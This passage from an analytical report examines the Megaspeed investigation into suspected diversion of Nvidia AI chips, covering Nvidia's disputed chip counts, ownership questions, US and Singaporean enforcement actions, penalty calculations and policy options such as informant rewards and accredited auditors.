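Tom's Hardware reports that some of the hardware came through Aivres, an American server company. Aivres is an affiliate of China's Inspur, which the United States had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military, according to *US senator wants Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed*, a summary of press reports. At the time, restrictions on a listed company did not automatically cover its affiliates, so buying from Aivres was not necessarily a violation. The purchases may help investigators, because BIS can search American export filings for any servers that Aivres shipped from the United States.

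The largest estimates of Megaspeed's business come from investigations by The Wall Street Journal and Fortune. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays the Journal's investigation, and House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cite Fortune's in a letter.

| Amount | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Planned purchases in the year from June 2024 | The New York Times |
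| $4.2 billion | Apex's prepayments to Megaspeed and other companies | Reuters, via Radar Digital |
| $4.6 billion | Nvidia equipment in Malaysian and Indonesian trade records | Bloomberg, via Radar Digital |
| $7.5 billion | Chips moved "to Chinese companies" | Fortune, via House Judiciary Committee Democrats |
| Nearly $12 billion | Orders arranged for Chinese companies | The Wall Street Journal, via Inquisitr |

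Adding these figures together could count some equipment twice, because Apex's payments may have bought some of the equipment in the trade records. In the last two figures, a chip "for" a Chinese company could be in a Malaysian data centre and used over the internet by an engineer in Hangzhou.

### What the site visit could establish

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) give the official chronology in a joint statement. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, by then its chief executive.

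The check took place in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The agents could have learned there who ran the company and seen its contracts and invoices, but they could not have counted chips in Malaysia or Indonesia. The two departments have not disclosed whether the agents saw any hardware.

BIS probably had no licence to check against, either. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, its suppliers needed no licence to deliver to Malaysia in 2024 or 2025 under the requirements BIS was enforcing. Without a licence, there would have been no approved quantity, named site or conditions on tenants. Investigators would have had to use sales records and customs data to assemble the information a licence file normally provides.

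Singapore opened its own investigation, and its police told Reuters in October 2025 that they were looking into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", Cherney reported. They have not specified which laws. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) reports that the investigation was still running in November 2026 and involved checking end users and documents.

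### The chips Nvidia did not count

In October 2025 Nvidia said its checks had found no sign of diversion. In mid-November it told Bloomberg that it had checked Megaspeed's hardware and found nothing out of place. It also said US officials had told it that it did not need to stop dealing with the company.

That same month, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia. Bloomberg found the shipments in Malaysian trade records (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company five months earlier and that the ban remains in place.

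Nvidia also says that Commerce has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but these cannot explain the November imports. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year used earlier for Johor, 17,544 replacements would imply a fleet of almost four million chips:

17,544 ÷ 0.0045 ≈ 3.9 million

It is more likely that a server maker or reseller already had the chips, perhaps under an order placed before June, or that a supplier ignored the ban or did not know about it. The purchase orders and the manufacturer's build records would show which explanation is right, because they give the dates and the sellers' names.

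Nvidia also gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners. Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 chips too low, a gap five times the number of chips in the invented Rayong data centre. An inspector working from Nvidia's list could have found every chip on it and still missed those 50,000.

In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data centre operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

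The discrepancy could have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed might have rented space under a subsidiary's name or through a broker, or moved its servers out after Nvidia's visit but before the reporters enquired. Nvidia's notes from the visit should include the address, the date and some serial numbers, and investigators could compare these details with the operators' leases and gate logs for that day. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy.

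Nvidia's explanation for the ban needs checking too. Around August 2026, its general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. But The New York Times published its investigation in October 2025, four months after the ban began. Whatever Nvidia wrote on its "no sell" list in June 2025 would be better evidence of what it knew then. According to Stanciuc, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026.

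### How the case left Commerce

There are two accounts of how the investigation moved to the Justice Department. The New York Times reported that Teter emailed the BIS agents in August 2025, writing that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). The agents refused a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case by the book, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

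In the joint statement, the departments describe an ordinary handover in which Justice took the lead after the June check. They do not mention Teter's emails or say when the handover happened.

The accounts are compatible on most points. Justice normally leads criminal cases, and it may have taken this one partly to protect the case from a complaint about improper contact. A company that is under investigation, or supplying records to an investigation, can contact the government through its lawyers. It is unclear whether Nvidia's contact with Kessler delayed or weakened the investigation. The emails, Justice's request to pause and the agents' work plans from before and after August would help to show whether it did.

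### November 2026

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, was spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and went on to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company for suspected breaches of local law. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said its own checks had found no evidence that chips had been diverted. Investigators could test these claims by comparing purchase and shipping records with the chips installed at Megaspeed's sites.

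Nvidia's board at first said that it did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back, then voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). The investigation continues, and independent directors are taking over supervision of export controls, according to GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026). Nvidia is also recruiting a head of compliance, who will report to a board committee. That reporting line should make it easier to question a sale the chief executive favours, though the board reinstated Huang before it had the investigation's findings.

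BIS released its rule on data centres serving Chinese companies on 16 November, four days after the resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Axios reported that Commerce had delayed action for a year, even though the Treasury pressed for it and President Trump approved it three times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly feared that new limits would worsen trade tensions with China.

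On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The six include Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Suppliers now need a licence to send the listed companies any item subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but does not assert that diversion happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Shipments already on their way have until 23 December to arrive. The listing does not by itself ban Megaspeed from renting out the chips it has, but it will make replacing them much harder.

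#### The congressional enquiries

Two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Lutnick on 19 November. They asked for records of Nvidia's contacts with the investigators, with a deadline of 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026). They want to establish what influence Nvidia had over the Commerce investigation.

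On 2 December Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate possible conflicts of interest, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026). A day earlier, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had requested briefings from Nvidia and the department.

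Separately, House Judiciary Committee Democrats, relying on press reports, accuse Lutnick himself of keeping Megaspeed off the Entity List. They also ask about Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment firm he used to run, which reportedly held more than $1.3 billion of Nvidia shares when he took office. He transferred his stake in the firm to trusts for his adult children. The shareholding is a reason to investigate but does not show that it affected any decision.

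The committee that decides on Entity List additions includes officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Its minutes should show when anyone first proposed adding Megaspeed, who objected and on what grounds. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The White House says Trump has complete confidence in him (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*).

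### Did chips go to China?

Nobody has proved publicly that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The main grounds for suspicion are the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count and the two operators that had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that the company's imports did not match data on how much hardware it was using.

A more specific lead concerns Shanghai. In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed boasted of a very large cluster in "a specific area" that it did not name. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, a Chinese company with the same branding claimed to have staff in South-East Asia and advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia chips near a Shanghai site. But engineers in Shanghai can manage servers in Malaysia remotely, and a Shanghai data centre could have bought smuggled chips from someone else. The advertisements therefore show a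 connection worth investigating, but they do not prove that Megaspeed shipped chips to Shanghai.

Nvidia and Megaspeed deny that chips were diverted, and Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. In late 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry saw no clear evidence of violations, but it has since begun checking with customs whether any of the chips left the country.

Checking serial numbers would settle most of this. Investigators could compare the server makers' build records with the hardware in racks and warehouses in Malaysia and Indonesia, then search Malaysian export declarations and gate logs for anything missing. A missing serial number that turned up in Shanghai, or in a repair request from China, would be strong evidence of diversion. Finding every chip in South-East Asia would largely clear Megaspeed of this accusation, although someone could have taken chips to China and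 brought them back.

### Did Chinese companies rent the chips lawfully?

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed rented much of its computing power to Alibaba. The January 2024 contract does not specify its purpose, but a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the contract was for renting AI capacity. Alibaba's public denial concerns diversion, so it does not contradict the reported rental.

Such a rental was lawful on the more natural reading of the rules before November 2026. BIS had said for years that providing computing power was not an export. But it now maintains that suppliers already needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for" a Chinese company, and Apex was an unusual tenant because it paid far in advance and received security. Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other rights to Apex, according to corporate records that The Straits Times reviewed.

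Lenders often take equipment as security without owning or controlling it. But if Megaspeed had defaulted and Apex had taken the servers, the transfer would have needed a licence because Apex's ultimate parent is Chinese.

The contract and the security agreement would show whether Apex chose the hardware or could claim it when the rental ended. The purchase orders would show whether Megaspeed bought particular servers for Apex after receiving its money. If so, prosecutors would have a better case that the chips were "for" Alibaba, although the companies could still argue that BIS's earlier advice allowed the arrangement.

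The November rule makes later rentals easier to judge. If Megaspeed rented all 17,544 GB300s to Alibaba, it would be providing about 700 million TPP, more than 58 times the threshold, even if each chip had only the 40,000 TPP of the older GB200. Allocation logs would show how many chips Alibaba actually had.

### Did Megaspeed hide its owners?

Ownership could matter more than either of the other questions. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, its suppliers have needed a licence for every delivery of these chips since November 2023. The deliveries could then be violations even if every chip stayed in Malaysia and no Chinese customer used one.

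In 2025 Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no shareholders in China, and that its sole owner, which also ran the business, was based elsewhere. But former US officials told The New York Times that Megaspeed's links to China and to sanctioned firms should have ruled out the sales. The US government has been investigating Megaspeed's ownership. The Entity List entries for Megaspeed in Singapore and Thailand include the alias "7Road International".

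An alias may be a former name. 7Road could have sold the business to an independent owner in 2023, in which case Nvidia's description would be accurate. The new owner could instead have been holding the shares on 7Road's behalf, and an ordinary share register would look the same in both cases.

Investigators need the 2023 sale agreement, proof that the buyer paid with its own money, and any agreement giving 7Road a say in the company or a right to buy it back. Singapore requires most companies to keep a register of the people who really control them, which is open to the police but not to the public. Board minutes and payroll records would show whether managers ran the company from Singapore or from China.

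Proving concealment would also require showing that the sellers did not know about a Chinese parent. The ownership form that Megaspeed gave Nvidia or its server suppliers would show what it told them. If the form named a Chinese parent, the sellers would have the most to explain.

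## Acting on a suspected violation

The audit in Rayong found that 536 chips were missing and 900 were rented to a group in Hangzhou. Suppose the operator has no licence for that rental, and the Taiwanese server maker has another 100 servers packed for the site.

### What the companies should do

The server maker should hold the shipment, along with any spare parts and software updates for the site. Under the EAR, a company that knows of a violation involving an item may not sell, move, finance or service it. If one of the missing servers came in for repair, the server maker would need BIS's permission to fix it.

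The seller should also stop its systems from deleting old emails, and preserve the order, the build records and its checks on the customer. These show what it knew when it shipped, so an innocent seller needs them as much as an investigator does. It can then ask the operator for particular records, such as gate and usage logs. A dishonest operator might delete them when asked, so the Thai government's auditor should ideally copy the logs first.

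A company makes a voluntary self-disclosure by sending BIS a short notice, and then normally has 180 days to submit a full account. The disclosure counts as voluntary only if it arrives before the US government has learned of the matter from another source and opened an enquiry. The operator in Rayong has little time, because the ministry that sent the auditor may tell the US government itself.

Under BIS's penalty guidelines, voluntary disclosure halves the figure from which BIS starts. At $250,000 each, the missing servers are worth:

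67 × $250,000 = $16.75 million

If BIS considers the case egregious, the starting figure could be as high as $33.5 million without disclosure and $16.75 million with it. In a less serious case, the limits would be $16.75 million and about $8.4 million, respectively.

Two settlements from 2026 fit these proportions. Bosch disclosed its shipments to Huawei, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its penalty was exactly half their value. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for sending $126 million of machines to a listed Chinese company through its South Korean subsidiary. That was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, and BIS gave the company no credit for disclosure in its announcement. The cases differed in other ways, so disclosure probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

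Disclosure has risks. The company can't take back the facts it discloses, and if employees broke the rules deliberately, BIS may refer the case to prosecutors. A company that tells only BIS may get no credit from the Justice Department, so its lawyers need to consider telling both. But BIS treats a deliberate decision to conceal a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty.

### What BIS can do

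BIS can issue subpoenas, tell a company to preserve documents, ask to interview its staff and detain cargo at American ports. Morrison Foerster adds that investigators sometimes copy the contents of a company's computers. BIS can also take several measures without proving a violation.

| Measure | What the government must show | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a supplier | An unacceptable risk of a prohibited use or diversion | The supplier needs a licence for stated goods or customers |
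| Temporary denial order | A violation is probably imminent | The company can't export or receive items subject to the EAR for up to 180 days, and BIS can renew the order |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests | Its suppliers need licences, which BIS usually refuses |
| Civil penalty | A violation, on the balance of the evidence | Up to $374,474 per violation (the figure set in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
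| Criminal conviction | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation |

A letter to suppliers is the quickest way to stop sales. In 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to American equipment makers about the Chinese foundry Hua Hong, which was not under trade sanctions, according to a brief by the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). But a letter binds only the companies that receive it, and a competitor without one may keep selling.

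Temporary denial orders and Entity List additions are preventive, so a reporter should not describe either as a finding of guilt.

### What must be proved

BIS can usually fine a company for breaking a rule, even by mistake. But some rules apply only if the company knew the relevant facts. If BIS accused the server maker of supplying chips for the Hangzhou group, BIS would have to show that the server maker knew of the arrangement, or was aware of a high probability of it, when it shipped the chips. The operator would have more difficulty claiming ignorance, because it signed the three contracts and could have traced the owners.

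For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. False labels and invented customers are useful evidence of that knowledge, since an honest exporter rarely has a reason to use them.

In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an action against a network that prosecutors say exported or tried to export at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. According to Morrison Foerster's account, people in American warehouses allegedly replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand and described the chips as "adapters". At the time of the announcement, one defendant, who had received more than $50 million in transfers from China, had already pleaded guilty. Two others, who ran technology companies in Virginia and New York, were facing charges.

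A larger case began on 1 October 2026, when agents arrested the owner of a Californian company. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) reports that the company was Earthmade Computer and that the alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024. These allegations are unproven, as are those in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors announced a superseding indictment on 8 December. The Earthmade arrest came about two years after the last alleged shipment, and even if the government wins the case, it is unlikely to recover the servers.

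### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have charged people with lying to the companies that sold the servers.

The case began with an anonymous tip. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that preliminary investigations showed servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. The police charged three men in February 2025 and a fourth person in April 2026.

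The main charges allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, senior officers of three Aperia Group companies told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Another defendant allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) adds that police barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

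On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person with 41 money-laundering offences, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Two companies linked to him allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and police say he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from fraud. Five people and six companies now face charges. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison and each money-laundering charge up to 10.

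An advantage of the fraud charge is that prosecutors don't have to prove the chips' TPP or trace the servers to China. They need to show that the defendants dishonestly made a false statement to a supplier, which they can do with an end-user statement and evidence of what the company planned. But there may be no fraud if the supplier knew the truth or never asked who would use the servers. Singapore Police Force (2025) said that customs officers were separately looking for breaches of the country's own trade laws.

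### Resellers and foreign companies

Suppose a server maker sells to a large, reputable distributor, which sells to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which sells to a front company that flies the servers to Shenzhen. The server maker may never have heard of the reseller or the front company. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a chipmaker or server builder is not responsible for such a resale unless it knew the reseller intended to divert the chips.

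The knowledge requirement protects honest sellers from liability for strangers' conduct, which seems fair. It also gives less honest sellers a reason to use as many intermediaries as possible. The ban on deliberately avoiding knowledge limits this tactic, but investigators still need evidence, such as an email telling staff not to ask about a distributor's customers. BIS could make that evidence easier to find by requiring large distributors to tell the manufacturer where the servers went.

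The reseller and the front company are liable too, because the controls still apply when the goods are resold or transferred. In January 2026, for example, a European company agreed to pay $1.5 million after its Chinese subsidiary transferred chipmaking items to a listed foundry within China, Morrison Foerster reports.

Collecting a fine from a foreign company is fairly easy if it has American customers, bank accounts or suppliers to protect. A front company formed for one deal may have nothing to seize, and its owners can start another. BIS can fine a front company in Kuala Lumpur, but it can't force the company to open its books. Prosecutors can ask another country to extradite the owner, although extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Fraud normally meets that requirement, but a breach of American export rules may not.

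Investigators in the host country can reach people and documents that BIS can't, but they may need American records. Singapore's police sought information about Super Micro for their investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. The police first asked the US authorities for help in July 2025 and have received little since, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). In February 2026 they concluded that they lacked the evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the possible false declarations. It is unclear whether Super Micro's records would have changed that conclusion.

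### When the project belongs to a government

If a foreign government owns or funds the data centre, the United States has to consider what it might lose by punishing the project. BIS needs that government's consent to inspect the site and may need its police and customs records.

Diplomatic pressure is the least risky response. Singapore's digital development minister discussed Megaspeed at a senior-level meeting in Washington during a visit on 12 and 13 November 2026, and both countries agreed to keep talking about the investigations (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*; AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*). The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reports that by 24 November they were working on a mechanism to help enforce the American controls.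 The talks may have helped, but BIS had also just made Singapore one of the five countries that need licences for advanced chips, which gave its government another reason to cooperate. Talks can also take long enough for an operator to delete its logs.

Suspending deliveries puts more pressure on the project. BIS can hold back the next batch of chips until inspectors have counted the previous one, and resume deliveries if they find an innocent explanation. This works only while the project still needs chips, parts or repairs.

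BIS can also revoke a licence. Revocation stops further shipments, but it doesn't recover chips already installed, and it removes the operator's main reason to admit inspectors. It makes most sense when BIS already has the evidence it needs or the project has refused inspection. If BIS revokes the licence too early, it may never find out where the missing chips went.

The November 2026 rule for countries that tolerate evasion contains the broadest measures. Besides import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export status, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider putting the foreign people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily banning exports to them. BIS can aim these last two measures at the operator and its managers, so using them is less likely to make it lose the help of the police and customs.

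A downgrade affects far more than data centres. When BIS raised the Emirates' status in July 2026, it made the government and approved companies eligible to receive certain military items, satellites and equipment for oil production and desalination without individual licences. Withdrawing that eligibility would hurt the Emirates, but it would also damage a military partnership that BIS gave as a reason for the upgrade, so Emirati officials may doubt that Washington would do it over a few hundred missing chips.

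The meaning of "tolerating" evasion is also unclear. Treating Singapore as a tolerant country because it doesn't enforce American controls would punish a government whose fraud case is producing evidence BIS can use. Similarly, in Rayong, the Thai government's own auditor found the missing chips. If the United States responded with import restrictions on Thailand, other governments would have less reason to send auditors.

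Morrison Foerster notes that BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule partly because the rule could complicate relations with important partners. A sensible order in most cases would be to act first against the people responsible, then suspend deliveries to the project, and penalise the country only if its government obstructs the investigation.

### Paying informants, accrediting auditors and enlarging BIS

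Fines deter smugglers only if investigators catch enough of them. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that they discover about a quarter of chip smuggling. Even if every discovery led to a fine of twice the goods' value, the average fine across all smuggling would be half their value:

25% × 2 = 50%

If fines were the only penalty, a smuggler with a high enough mark-up could still make money. Detecting half of all smuggling would double the average fine even if the maximum stayed the same.

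The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines BIS collects as a result of their tips. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials', that would be between $25 million and $76 million. Informants could be especially useful against unlicensed remote access, because an employee may know that a respectable tenant is a front for someone else even when every contract and log looks normal.

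Singapore's case shows how much can follow from a single tip, although nothing suggests that anyone paid for it. Rewards would also attract weak or malicious reports, which BIS would have to check. A share of a fine is worth nothing if the culprit is a Hong Kong shell company with no assets. A fixed payment for information that leads investigators to the chips would suit those cases better.

Accredited private auditors could visit many more sites than BIS can. An operator that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer a lenient one, so BIS could assign the auditors itself, repeat a few of their inspections at random and withdraw accreditation from those who miss problems.

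Avellar and Grunewald favour using private companies because BIS has so few people, but they stress that checks only detect violations and that someone must investigate the findings. Auditors and informants would therefore give BIS more work, at least at first. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 per cent for 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, but tips and audit reports would pile up unread without more investigators.

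### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Opponents of tighter controls argue that stronger enforcement will help Chinese suppliers. A Malaysian company that has to wait for a licence, disclose its owners and admit inspectors may decide to buy from Huawei. Once its engineers have written software for Huawei's chips, it may not switch back to American ones, and American chipmakers will have less revenue to spend on research. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a related argument when he said that licensed H200 sales to China "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

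A customer refused an ordinary American component can often buy a similar one elsewhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that the Affiliates Rule would mostly catch goods with many foreign substitutes, and that allied governments have no equivalent of the Entity List (SIA, 2025). There are also signs of interest in Chinese AI chips outside China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using Huawei chips, then withdrew the remarks.

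But the association was writing mainly about goods with few or no controls. Advanced AI chips are harder to replace, because Chinese foundries have struggled to make them at scale, according to FDD. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which suggests that Chinese suppliers couldn't meet demand even at home. A foreign buyer that switches to Chinese chips may also still face American law. Morrison Foerster notes that in May 2025 BIS announced a presumption that dealings in certain Chinese AI chips violate US export controls.

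The objection is also stronger against new licence requirements than against enforcement of existing ones, because a slow licence might keep chips from a lawful buyer in Malaysia, while arresting a smuggler does not. The cloud contracts that SemiAnalysis counted as delayed or cancelled after the November rule show that business was lost or postponed, but not that the customers bought Chinese chips instead. Orders for Huawei servers from companies outside China that had previously used Nvidia's would be better evidence of switching. If Chinese factories start making enough chips to export in large numbers, such orders will become more likely, and BIS will have more reason to decide honest buyers' applications quickly.
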